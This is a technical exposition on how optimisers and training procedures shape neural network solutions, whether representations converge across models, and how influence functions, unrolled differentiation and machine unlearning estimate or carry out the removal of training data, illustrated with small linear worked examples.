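Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that researchers should choose optimisers for the kind of solution they produce as well as for speed. They trained small networks on three versions of a set of handwritten digits in turn, each with the pixels in a different order. Shampoo, an optimiser whose preconditioner accounts for interactions between weights, forgot less of the earlier versions than SGD or AdamW (Adam with weight decay). From the same starting weights, it also produced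 representations that occupied fewer dimensions. Pascanu and colleagues describe their examples as closer to thought experiments than to evidence about large models. They stopped training early, so the difference does not depend on fitting the training data exactly. *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape* (2026) likewise reports that two optimisers found qualitatively different solutions with similar test performance when training was stopped early.

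### Internal representations

A network's representation of an input is the list of its units' activations on that input. Separately trained networks often develop similar representations. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) finds the same large-scale organisation across four seeds of a small language model, with some unexplained differences. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) identifies units whose activations are highly correlated across five GPT-2 models trained from scratch. More than 80% of these units remained highly correlated across the models at later stages of training, and removing them raised the loss significantly.

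Van der Wal and colleagues trained small classifiers to extract grammatical and other linguistic information from their models' representations. The amount they could extract changed over training in nearly the same way for every seed. This shows that the models encoded similar information, though they may have encoded it in different forms.

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and co-authors proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which predicts that models' representations converge as the models become more capable, even if they have different architectures or one learns from images and the other from text. If this is right, the data and the world they describe would determine much of what a capable model learns.

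How similar two networks appear depends heavily on the measure used. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that common scores are too high for wide and deep networks. One such score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), runs from 0 to 1 and compares how two networks arrange the same inputs relative to one another. Two unrelated sets of 1,000 random vectors, with 1,000 entries per vector, have a CKA of about 0.5. Many studies also report the best match over all pairs of layers, which raises the scores of deep networks because they have more pairs.

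Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the inputs of one network so that they no longer matched the other's. They recomputed the score many times and counted only similarity above the level that shuffling produced. After this correction, the convergence in overall arrangement largely disappeared. Different models still placed the same inputs close together, but not at the same distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) disputes part of this conclusion. It finds that relations between distant inputs converge too, but agrees that the match is much weaker when the measure requires equal distances.

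Architecture can also make representations similar. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between untrained models and 0.612 between trained ones, for language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights. A high CKA between two trained networks is therefore weak evidence that the data made them similar, especially if they share an architecture.

Separately trained networks can have similar representations but different weights. When Kim and colleagues averaged the weights of separately pre-trained language models, the averaged model performed close to chance on standard tests. Li and Shen obtained low losses between such models only after adjusting for the architecture's symmetries.

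### Language models that do not fit their data exactly

Large language models often see most of their pre-training data only once and finish training with a loss well above zero. Some of that loss is unavoidable on new text, because the same words can have several continuations. If two continuations are equally likely, the lowest possible average loss is log 2, or about 0.69. A large enough model could memorise much of a fixed training set, since long passages rarely repeat, but a single pass is not enough to do so.

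Several results in the theory therefore do not apply directly:

- The formula for the dimension of the zero-loss set describes only exact fits.
- Theorems about benign overfitting assume that the model reproduces the noise in every label.
- The nearest-solution rule describes where training ends once the error reaches zero.
- The maximum-margin results require a model that classifies every training example correctly, followed by very long training.

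The effect of mini-batch noise also depends on whether training data is repeated. *Beyond Implicit Bias* (Vyas, Morwani and colleagues, 2023) compared training on repeated and fresh data, using image networks and a small GPT-2 model. Small batches eventually led to a lower test loss than large ones on repeated data, but large batches did better on fresh data after any given number of steps. When a run switched from small to large batches partway through, its loss soon followed the curve of a run that had used large batches from the start, apart from a shift in time, and the functions the two networks computed became similar. This suggests that small-batch noise mainly slows training on fresh data and does not lead it to a different kind of solution. The experiments varied the batch size, so they do not rule out an effect of the optimiser.

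Other parts of the argument hold even when the network does not fit the training data exactly. Reordering hidden units preserves the function at any loss. Plain gradient descent without weight decay never moves the weights along directions that the data do not cover, and a preconditioner changes the direction of each step from the start of training. For very wide networks, the kernel formula gives the distribution of predictions across random seeds at any time during training.

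Training on fresh data removes one source of ambiguity in principle. Each new batch gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected loss over all text, and only one set of predictions minimises that loss. Language models that matched the true distribution perfectly would all make the same predictions, as Fehlauer and colleagues point out, but their weights could still differ.

Real training stops long before that point, and the running example shows why predictions on rare inputs are the last to settle. Suppose a linear model sees a million examples, once each, with a learning rate of 0.1. All of them are (1, 2) with label 5, except for one (1, 0) with label 1 somewhere in the middle. Only the weights (1, 2) fit both kinds of example, and training from (0, 0) reaches them. Training from (3, 0) first approaches (3.4, 0.8). The rare example then moves the weights slightly, and after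 the remaining examples the model predicts about 3.2 for (1, 0) instead of 1. The average losses of the two models differ by only about 0.000002. The disagreement of real language models on rare tokens is consistent with this mechanism, although their training is far more complicated.

The theory of exact fitting may describe fine-tuning better than pre-training, because fine-tuning often makes several passes over a small data set. But it may become more relevant to pre-training too. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the computation used for pre-training grows about fourfold a year, while the supply of web text grows by about 3% a year. Developers who run short of new text can repeat what they have. Kim and colleagues did this, making up to 16 passes over their data in their best single-model runs. Their models eventually overfitted unless they used much stronger weight decay than usual.

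## Predicting the effect of removing training data

Developers often want to know how a model would behave if a particular example had not been in its training set. Knowing this could help them trace a mistake, find a wrong label or delete somebody's personal data. They can test it directly by training again without the example and comparing the two models, a method called leave-one-out retraining. If many weight settings fit the remaining data, the result depends on how the developer retrains.

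### One deletion, several answers

Suppose a linear model trains on the input (1, 2) with label 5 and the input (1, 0) with label 3. Only the weights (3, 1) fit both, so training reaches them from any starting point. If we remove (1, 0), all the weights on a line fit the remaining example exactly, and the training procedure determines which of them the second run reaches.

| Training without (1, 0) | Weights | Prediction on (1, 0) | Change |
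|---|---|---|---|
| From (0, 0) | (1, 2) | 1 | −2 |
| From (0, 0), preconditioner diag(4, 1) | (2.5, 1.25) | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| From (3, 0) | (3.4, 0.8) | 3.4 | +0.4 |
| From the trained weights (3, 1) | (3, 1) | 3 | 0 |

All four models fit the remaining example exactly. Retraining from the original initial weights is called a cold start, and continuing from the trained weights, as in the last row, is called a warm start. When the loss has a single minimum, both lead to the same model.

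### The influence function

Retraining once for every example takes too much computation for large data sets. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. They are a statistical method from the 1970s that Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought to modern machine learning in 2017.

Let J(θ) be the average loss over N training examples, θ* its minimum, and ℓ(θ) the loss on the example in question. Reducing that example's weight by ε changes the objective to J(θ) − εℓ(θ), and ε = 1/N removes the example completely. At the new minimum θ(ε) the gradient is zero:

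∇J(θ(ε)) − ε∇ℓ(θ(ε)) = 0

Differentiating with respect to ε at ε = 0 gives Hθ′(0) = ∇ℓ(θ*), where H is the Hessian of J at θ*. If H has an inverse, following this slope as far as ε = 1/N gives the estimate

θ(1/N) ≈ θ* + (1/N) H⁻¹∇ℓ(θ*)

The estimated change in a test loss is the gradient of that loss times the estimated change in the weights.

The estimate is accurate for simple models with one minimum. Suppose a model is a single number, fitted to 100 labels with mean 2 by minimising half the mean squared error. The minimum is then θ* = 2, and H = 1. For an example with label 7, ∇ℓ is 2 − 7 = −5, so the formula gives 1.95 as the new value after removing that example, close to the exact value of 1.9495.

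The derivation assumes that J(θ) − εℓ(θ) has exactly one minimum for each ε. On a surface of global minima, the Hessian H has a zero eigenvalue for every direction along the surface, so it has no inverse. For instance, if (1, 2) is the only training example, H has the rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) and maps (2, −1) to zero.

*On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues, 2022) points out that the response to a change in the objective is undefined when the Hessian H is singular, because if r solves Hr = ∇ℓ, so does r + z for any z with Hz = 0. The paper uses the pseudoinverse, which selects the solution with the smallest norm, but this choice is a convention.

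Exact fits cause a further problem. Under squared error, ∇ℓ is zero for any example the model fits exactly, so the formula predicts no change. In the two-example case, this prediction is correct as long as (1, 0) has any positive weight, because only (3, 1) gives zero loss on both examples. When the weight reaches zero, the single minimum becomes a line of minima. The slope at ε = 0 contains no information about this jump.

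Inverting H directly takes a number of operations proportional to the cube of the number of weights, so for neural networks engineers approximate the inverse with iterative solvers. They also usually approximate H with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which has no negative eigenvalues for the usual losses, and add damping λI to make it invertible. Stopping the solver early also acts like damping. Vicol and colleagues show that for a common solver with step size α, stopping after K terms is roughly equivalent to damping of strength 1/(αK).

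### What influence functions estimate in networks

In 2020 Samyadeep Basu and co-authors found that influence functions often fail to predict the results of retraining neural networks, and called them fragile. Bae and colleagues divide the mismatch into five parts:

- The warm-start gap is the difference between retraining from a cold start and from a warm one. An influence function describes a small change near the trained weights, so it is closer to a warm start. Bae and colleagues cite Lee, Arora, Bartlett, Amari and their co-authors to explain this gap.
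- The proximity gap comes from damping, which has the same effect as a penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖² for moving away from the trained weights θˢ.
- The non-convergence gap arises because developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. If training then continues without an example, much of the change comes from the extra training.
- The linearisation error comes from treating the response to the deletion as a straight line.
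- The solver error comes from computing H⁻¹∇ℓ only approximately.

Only the last two are errors of approximation. The first three arise because an influence function estimates something other than the result of retraining. Bae and colleagues call this other quantity the proximal Bregman response function. It is the weight vector that minimises

(1/N) Σᵢ D(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θˢ, xᵢ)) − (1/N) ℓ(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

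Here D is the Bregman divergence, a loss-dependent measure of the difference between two outputs. For squared error, it is half the squared difference. The first term keeps the predictions on the training inputs close to those of the trained model, the second raises the loss on the removed example, and the third keeps the weights close to θˢ. Without the second term, θˢ would minimise this objective even if training had stopped early.

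For example, suppose the model that averages 100 labels starts at 0 and stops at 1, halfway to the mean of 2. Removing a label of 7 and then training to the minimum raises the model's estimate to about 1.95, although removing a high label should lower it. The proximal Bregman response function without damping gives 0.939, and the influence function gives 0.94. Both measure the effect of the deletion without including the effect of longer training.

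Bae and colleagues trained each network on its full training set, then retrained it 20 times, leaving out a different random example each time. Cold starts reused the original initial weights. Warm starts and the response function started from the trained weights and ran for half as many passes over the data. The table compares influence estimates of the change in test loss with the change each procedure produced, for networks trained on a tenth of MNIST. Each cell gives the Pearson correlation, then the Spearman rank correlation.

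| Network | Response function | Warm start | Cold start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.22 / 0.35 | −0.55 / 0.01 |
| LeNet | 0.93 / 0.52 | 0.32 / 0.25 | −0.19 / 0.12 |
| AlexNet | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.51 / 0.58 | −0.16 / −0.08 |
| VGG13 | 0.98 / 0.77 | −0.28 / −0.51 | 0.45 / −0.07 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.81 / 0.76 | 0.02 / 0.09 | 0.09 / −0.06 |

The correlation of −0.55 for the multilayer perceptron is probably due to a few extreme values, since the rank correlation is 0.01. With only 20 deletions, two unrelated quantities can also show a correlation of 0.4 by chance. The negative figure therefore does not show that influence functions predict the opposite of what happens.

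Bae and colleagues constructed the response function so that its linear approximation is the influence formula, which makes the high correlations less surprising. The correlations show that linearisation and the solver add little error, but they do not show that the response function measures what a developer wants to know. It may be enough for some purposes, since Bae and colleagues find that it can replace retraining for identifying influential or mislabelled examples.

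The first three gaps were larger than the last two errors in every neural network tested, including image classifiers, an autoencoder and a small language model. In the language model, most of the mismatch came from stopping before convergence. All five parts were small for logistic regression with weight decay, which has a single minimum. Stronger weight decay also reduced the mismatch in a multilayer perceptron, but removing more examples at once widened the warm-start gap.

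### How warm starts preserve earlier training

A warm start can preserve the effect of data that no longer appear in the objective. Training from zero weights on the input (1, 0) with label 3 ends at weights (3, 0). If training then switches to the input (1, 2) with label 5, it ends at weights (3.4, 0.8), and the model predicts 3.4 on (1, 0). A model trained from zero on (1, 2) alone predicts 1 on (1, 0).

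If training keeps alternating between the two examples, the weights move to (3, 0.8), then (3.08, 0.96), and approach (3, 1), which fits both. Each stage moves them to the nearest exact fit for the current example. Vicol and colleagues identify this procedure as the Kaczmarz algorithm, a 1937 method for solving systems of linear equations.

They study problems in which one optimisation adjusts the data or settings used by another. In dataset distillation, for example, the outer optimisation adjusts a few synthetic examples so that a model trained on them performs well on real data. The model is never trained on the real data, so one might expect the synthetic examples to contain everything it learns about that data.

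Vicol and colleagues tested this on MNIST with a single synthetic image and an adjustable label that could mix the ten digits.

| Accuracy on the original digits | 1 synthetic image | 10 synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| Cold start after each change to the images | 30.7% | 89.1% |
| Warm start throughout | 90.8% | 97.5% |
| Retrained from scratch on the final warm-start images | 12.9% | 17.1% |

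With warm starts, the single image and its label kept changing, and the weights accumulated information from each version. The final image alone was almost useless for training a new model. Vicol and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained on 50 digits and used validation data to tune a network that transformed the training images. The warm-started model reached 92.8% accuracy on the validation data, but retraining with the final transformation gave 9.2%. They warn that information can leak from validation data into the weights in this way, so developers may overestimate how well a model will do on new data.

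### Differentiating through the training run

Instead of asking how the minimum moves, one can ask how the end point of an actual training run moves. This method, called unrolled differentiation, follows the effect of a deletion through every step. For gradient descent on the full training set, let rₜ be the estimated change in the weights after t steps, with r₀ = 0. Then

rₜ₊₁ = (I − ηHₜ) rₜ + (η/N) ∇ℓ(θₜ)

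where Hₜ is the Hessian at step t. The second term is the direct effect of leaving the example out of the current step. The first carries earlier effects forward. They fade in directions where the loss is strongly curved and persist in directions where it is flat. The calculation does not require a unique minimum or convergence, and it can take account of the optimiser, the learning rate and the order of the examples.

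Unrolling usually requires storing the weights from every step. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, propose a cheaper approximation called SOURCE, which needs only a few saved copies of the weights. It divides the run into segments and treats the average Hessian and gradient as constant within each one. In a direction with curvature σ, a segment of K steps multiplies the average gradient by

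(1 − e^(−ηKσ)) / σ

and later segments shrink the result by their own factors e^(−ηKσ). For large σ, the expression is close to 1/σ, as in the influence function. As σ approaches zero, it approaches ηK instead of growing without limit, so flat directions cause no difficulty. With one segment, SOURCE is approximately an influence function with damping 1/(ηK).

In the averaging example that stopped halfway, suppose the steps are very small and we leave the label 7 out of every step without giving the other labels more weight. The end point then falls by 0.0320. SOURCE, with one segment and the gradient averaged over the whole run, predicts a fall of 0.0322. The influence function at the final weights predicts a fall of 0.06, because it doesn't account for how little training had taken place.

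To test SOURCE on networks, Bae and colleagues chose 100 random subsets of the training data, often containing half of it, and retrained on each subset between 5 and 100 times. They checked how well each method ranked the subsets by their average effect on a test example. With a single trained model, SOURCE consistently did better than the existing methods, most clearly when training had stopped early or had used two data sets in succession. Averaging estimates over ten separately trained models improved most methods considerably, and SOURCE then scored highest on every standard task except one CIFAR-10 test.

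All the methods did much worse when retraining left out only one example. The test itself may be the cause, because removing one example usually changes a network less than changing the random seed does.

### Noise and the distribution of trained models

Researchers can reduce the noise from random seeds by retraining many times with and without a training example and comparing the average predictions. Suppose a prediction has standard deviation s between seeds and removing the example shifts its mean by δ. With R runs of each kind, the difference between the averages has a standard error of s√(2/R). The shift is twice the standard error when R = 8s²/δ². If δ is 1% of s, that means 80,000 runs with the example and 80,000 without it.

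Using the same seed for both runs may not help much, because training can amplify tiny differences until they affect the result as much as a new seed would. The cold starts in the 2022 experiments reused the initial weights, but each comparison involved only one retrained network.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) proposes treating the trained model as a random variable and predicting how removing an example changes the distribution of models over random seeds. On this view, leave-one-out retraining is "not broken, just noisy". A method can predict the distribution well even if it cannot predict the outcome of any single run.

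Removing a training example can affect how much predictions vary between seeds, as well as their mean. In a small regression task, removing one example shifted the mean prediction at a test point more than removing any other. Removing a different example barely changed the mean but made the predictions vary much more between seeds. On MNIST, Mlodozeniec and colleagues used influence functions to find examples whose removal would make the network's outputs vary less from run to run, and retraining without them confirmed the effect.

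To estimate the new distribution, one can train several models on the full data and shift each model's weights by its own influence estimate. Mlodozeniec and colleagues justify this without assuming a unique minimum. They prove that if the learning rate decays suitably and training converges to local minima, the unrolled derivative approaches the sum of the influence function, computed with the pseudoinverse, and a component along flat directions. This component depends on the path of training, and influence functions omit it. In a test with models that predicted the strength of concrete, it barely affected the predictions, and late in training the estimates from the unrolled derivative and from influence functions had a correlation of about 0.9.

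The theorem requires, among other things, that the removed example's gradient have no component along the flat directions. It also covers only small reductions in an example's weight, not the jump that can occur when that weight reaches zero. In the two-example case, long training brings both the unrolled derivative and the influence function to zero, but retraining the model from zero weights without (1, 0) changes the prediction on that input from 3 to 1.

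### Deleting data from a trained model

Privacy laws such as the European Union's GDPR give people a right to have their data erased, and this right may extend to models trained on those data. Exact deletion, or exact unlearning, means retraining without the data. Dividing the data into separate parts, training a network on each and combining their outputs reduces the computation needed, because a deletion then affects only one network. Approximate methods adjust the trained weights to be close to those that retraining would have produced.

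*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that closeness to a retrained model cannot define deletion, because different data can produce the same weights. In the running example, the input (−1, −2) with label −5 gives the same loss as (1, 2) with label 5 for every choice of weights. Training on either one therefore takes the same steps, and nobody can tell from the final weights, or any earlier ones, which input the developer used.

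Thudi and colleagues extend the argument to a developer who keeps a log of the weights and the mini-batch at each step. They call a log forged if it replaces the original mini-batches with others that produce almost the same steps. Their proof uses the fact that the average gradient of a large random batch is close to the average over the whole distribution. If the gradients of single examples have total variance σ², a batch of b examples misses that average by ε or more with probability at most σ²/(bε²). Two large batches with no examples in common therefore usually give similar steps. A dishonest developer could replace every batch that contains the deleted example, leave the model unchanged and present the new log as evidence of retraining without it.

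On MNIST, they generated many random batches without the example and chose the one that best reproduced the original training step. With batches of 1,000 images, the resulting weights differed from the originals by about 10⁻⁶. They also prove that forged logs exist when the developer can choose the batch size and draw unlimited data. They conclude that deletion is only well defined as a property of the procedure, and that outsiders must be able to check which procedure the developer followed. They call the experiments initial results and acknowledge that some verification methods may detect their attack.

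Later work disputes how serious the threat is. Recomputing a training step on different hardware introduces small rounding errors, so a verifier has to tolerate some mismatch. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured these errors and found that existing forgeries often produce mismatches several orders of magnitude larger, so a verifier who knows the normal size of rounding errors can detect the forgeries. They cite Teodora Baluta and co-authors' argument that verifiers should accept no error, but consider this unrealistic when the original hardware is unavailable. Exact forgeries may exist in theory, but Suliman and colleagues conjecture that finding one made of valid images and labels may be computationally infeasible.

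*The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) proves that data points whose gradients match a given example's gradient to within a small tolerance ε are rare. Under mild assumptions, the volume of the set of such points shrinks like ε^((d−r)/2) as ε falls, where d is the dimension of the data and r is roughly the number of directions in which changing the data barely changes the gradient. If d − r is 100, halving ε reduces this volume by a factor of about 10¹⁵. These replies make a training log, which records the procedure, more credible as evidence, but they do not show that the final weights alone can prove a deletion.

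Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2025), in *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization*, address how to choose a target for unlearning. A model that fits all its training data exactly also fits the data that remain after a deletion, so it already minimises the loss that retraining would use. Its gradients on the remaining and deleted examples are all zero. They prove that any method that updates the weights using only these gradients and mean-zero random noise, including methods based on influence functions, only adds the noise to the weights.

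They propose defining the target as the simplest model that fits the remaining data, for example the one with the smallest norm. Their method approaches this target by changing the weights only in directions that leave the predictions on the remaining examples unchanged to first order. In the two-example case, the trained weights are (3, 1), and the only such direction is (2, −1). The smallest weight vector on the line through (3, 1) in that direction is (3, 1) − (2, −1) = (1, 2), which is also the result of retraining from zero.

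For linear models the method can reach this target exactly, but the guarantees are weaker for nonlinear networks. The target can also differ from the result of retraining. If a developer's original run started at (3, 0), retraining from there without the example (1, 0) would give (3.4, 0.8), and that model is as free of the deleted example's influence as the one at (1, 2).
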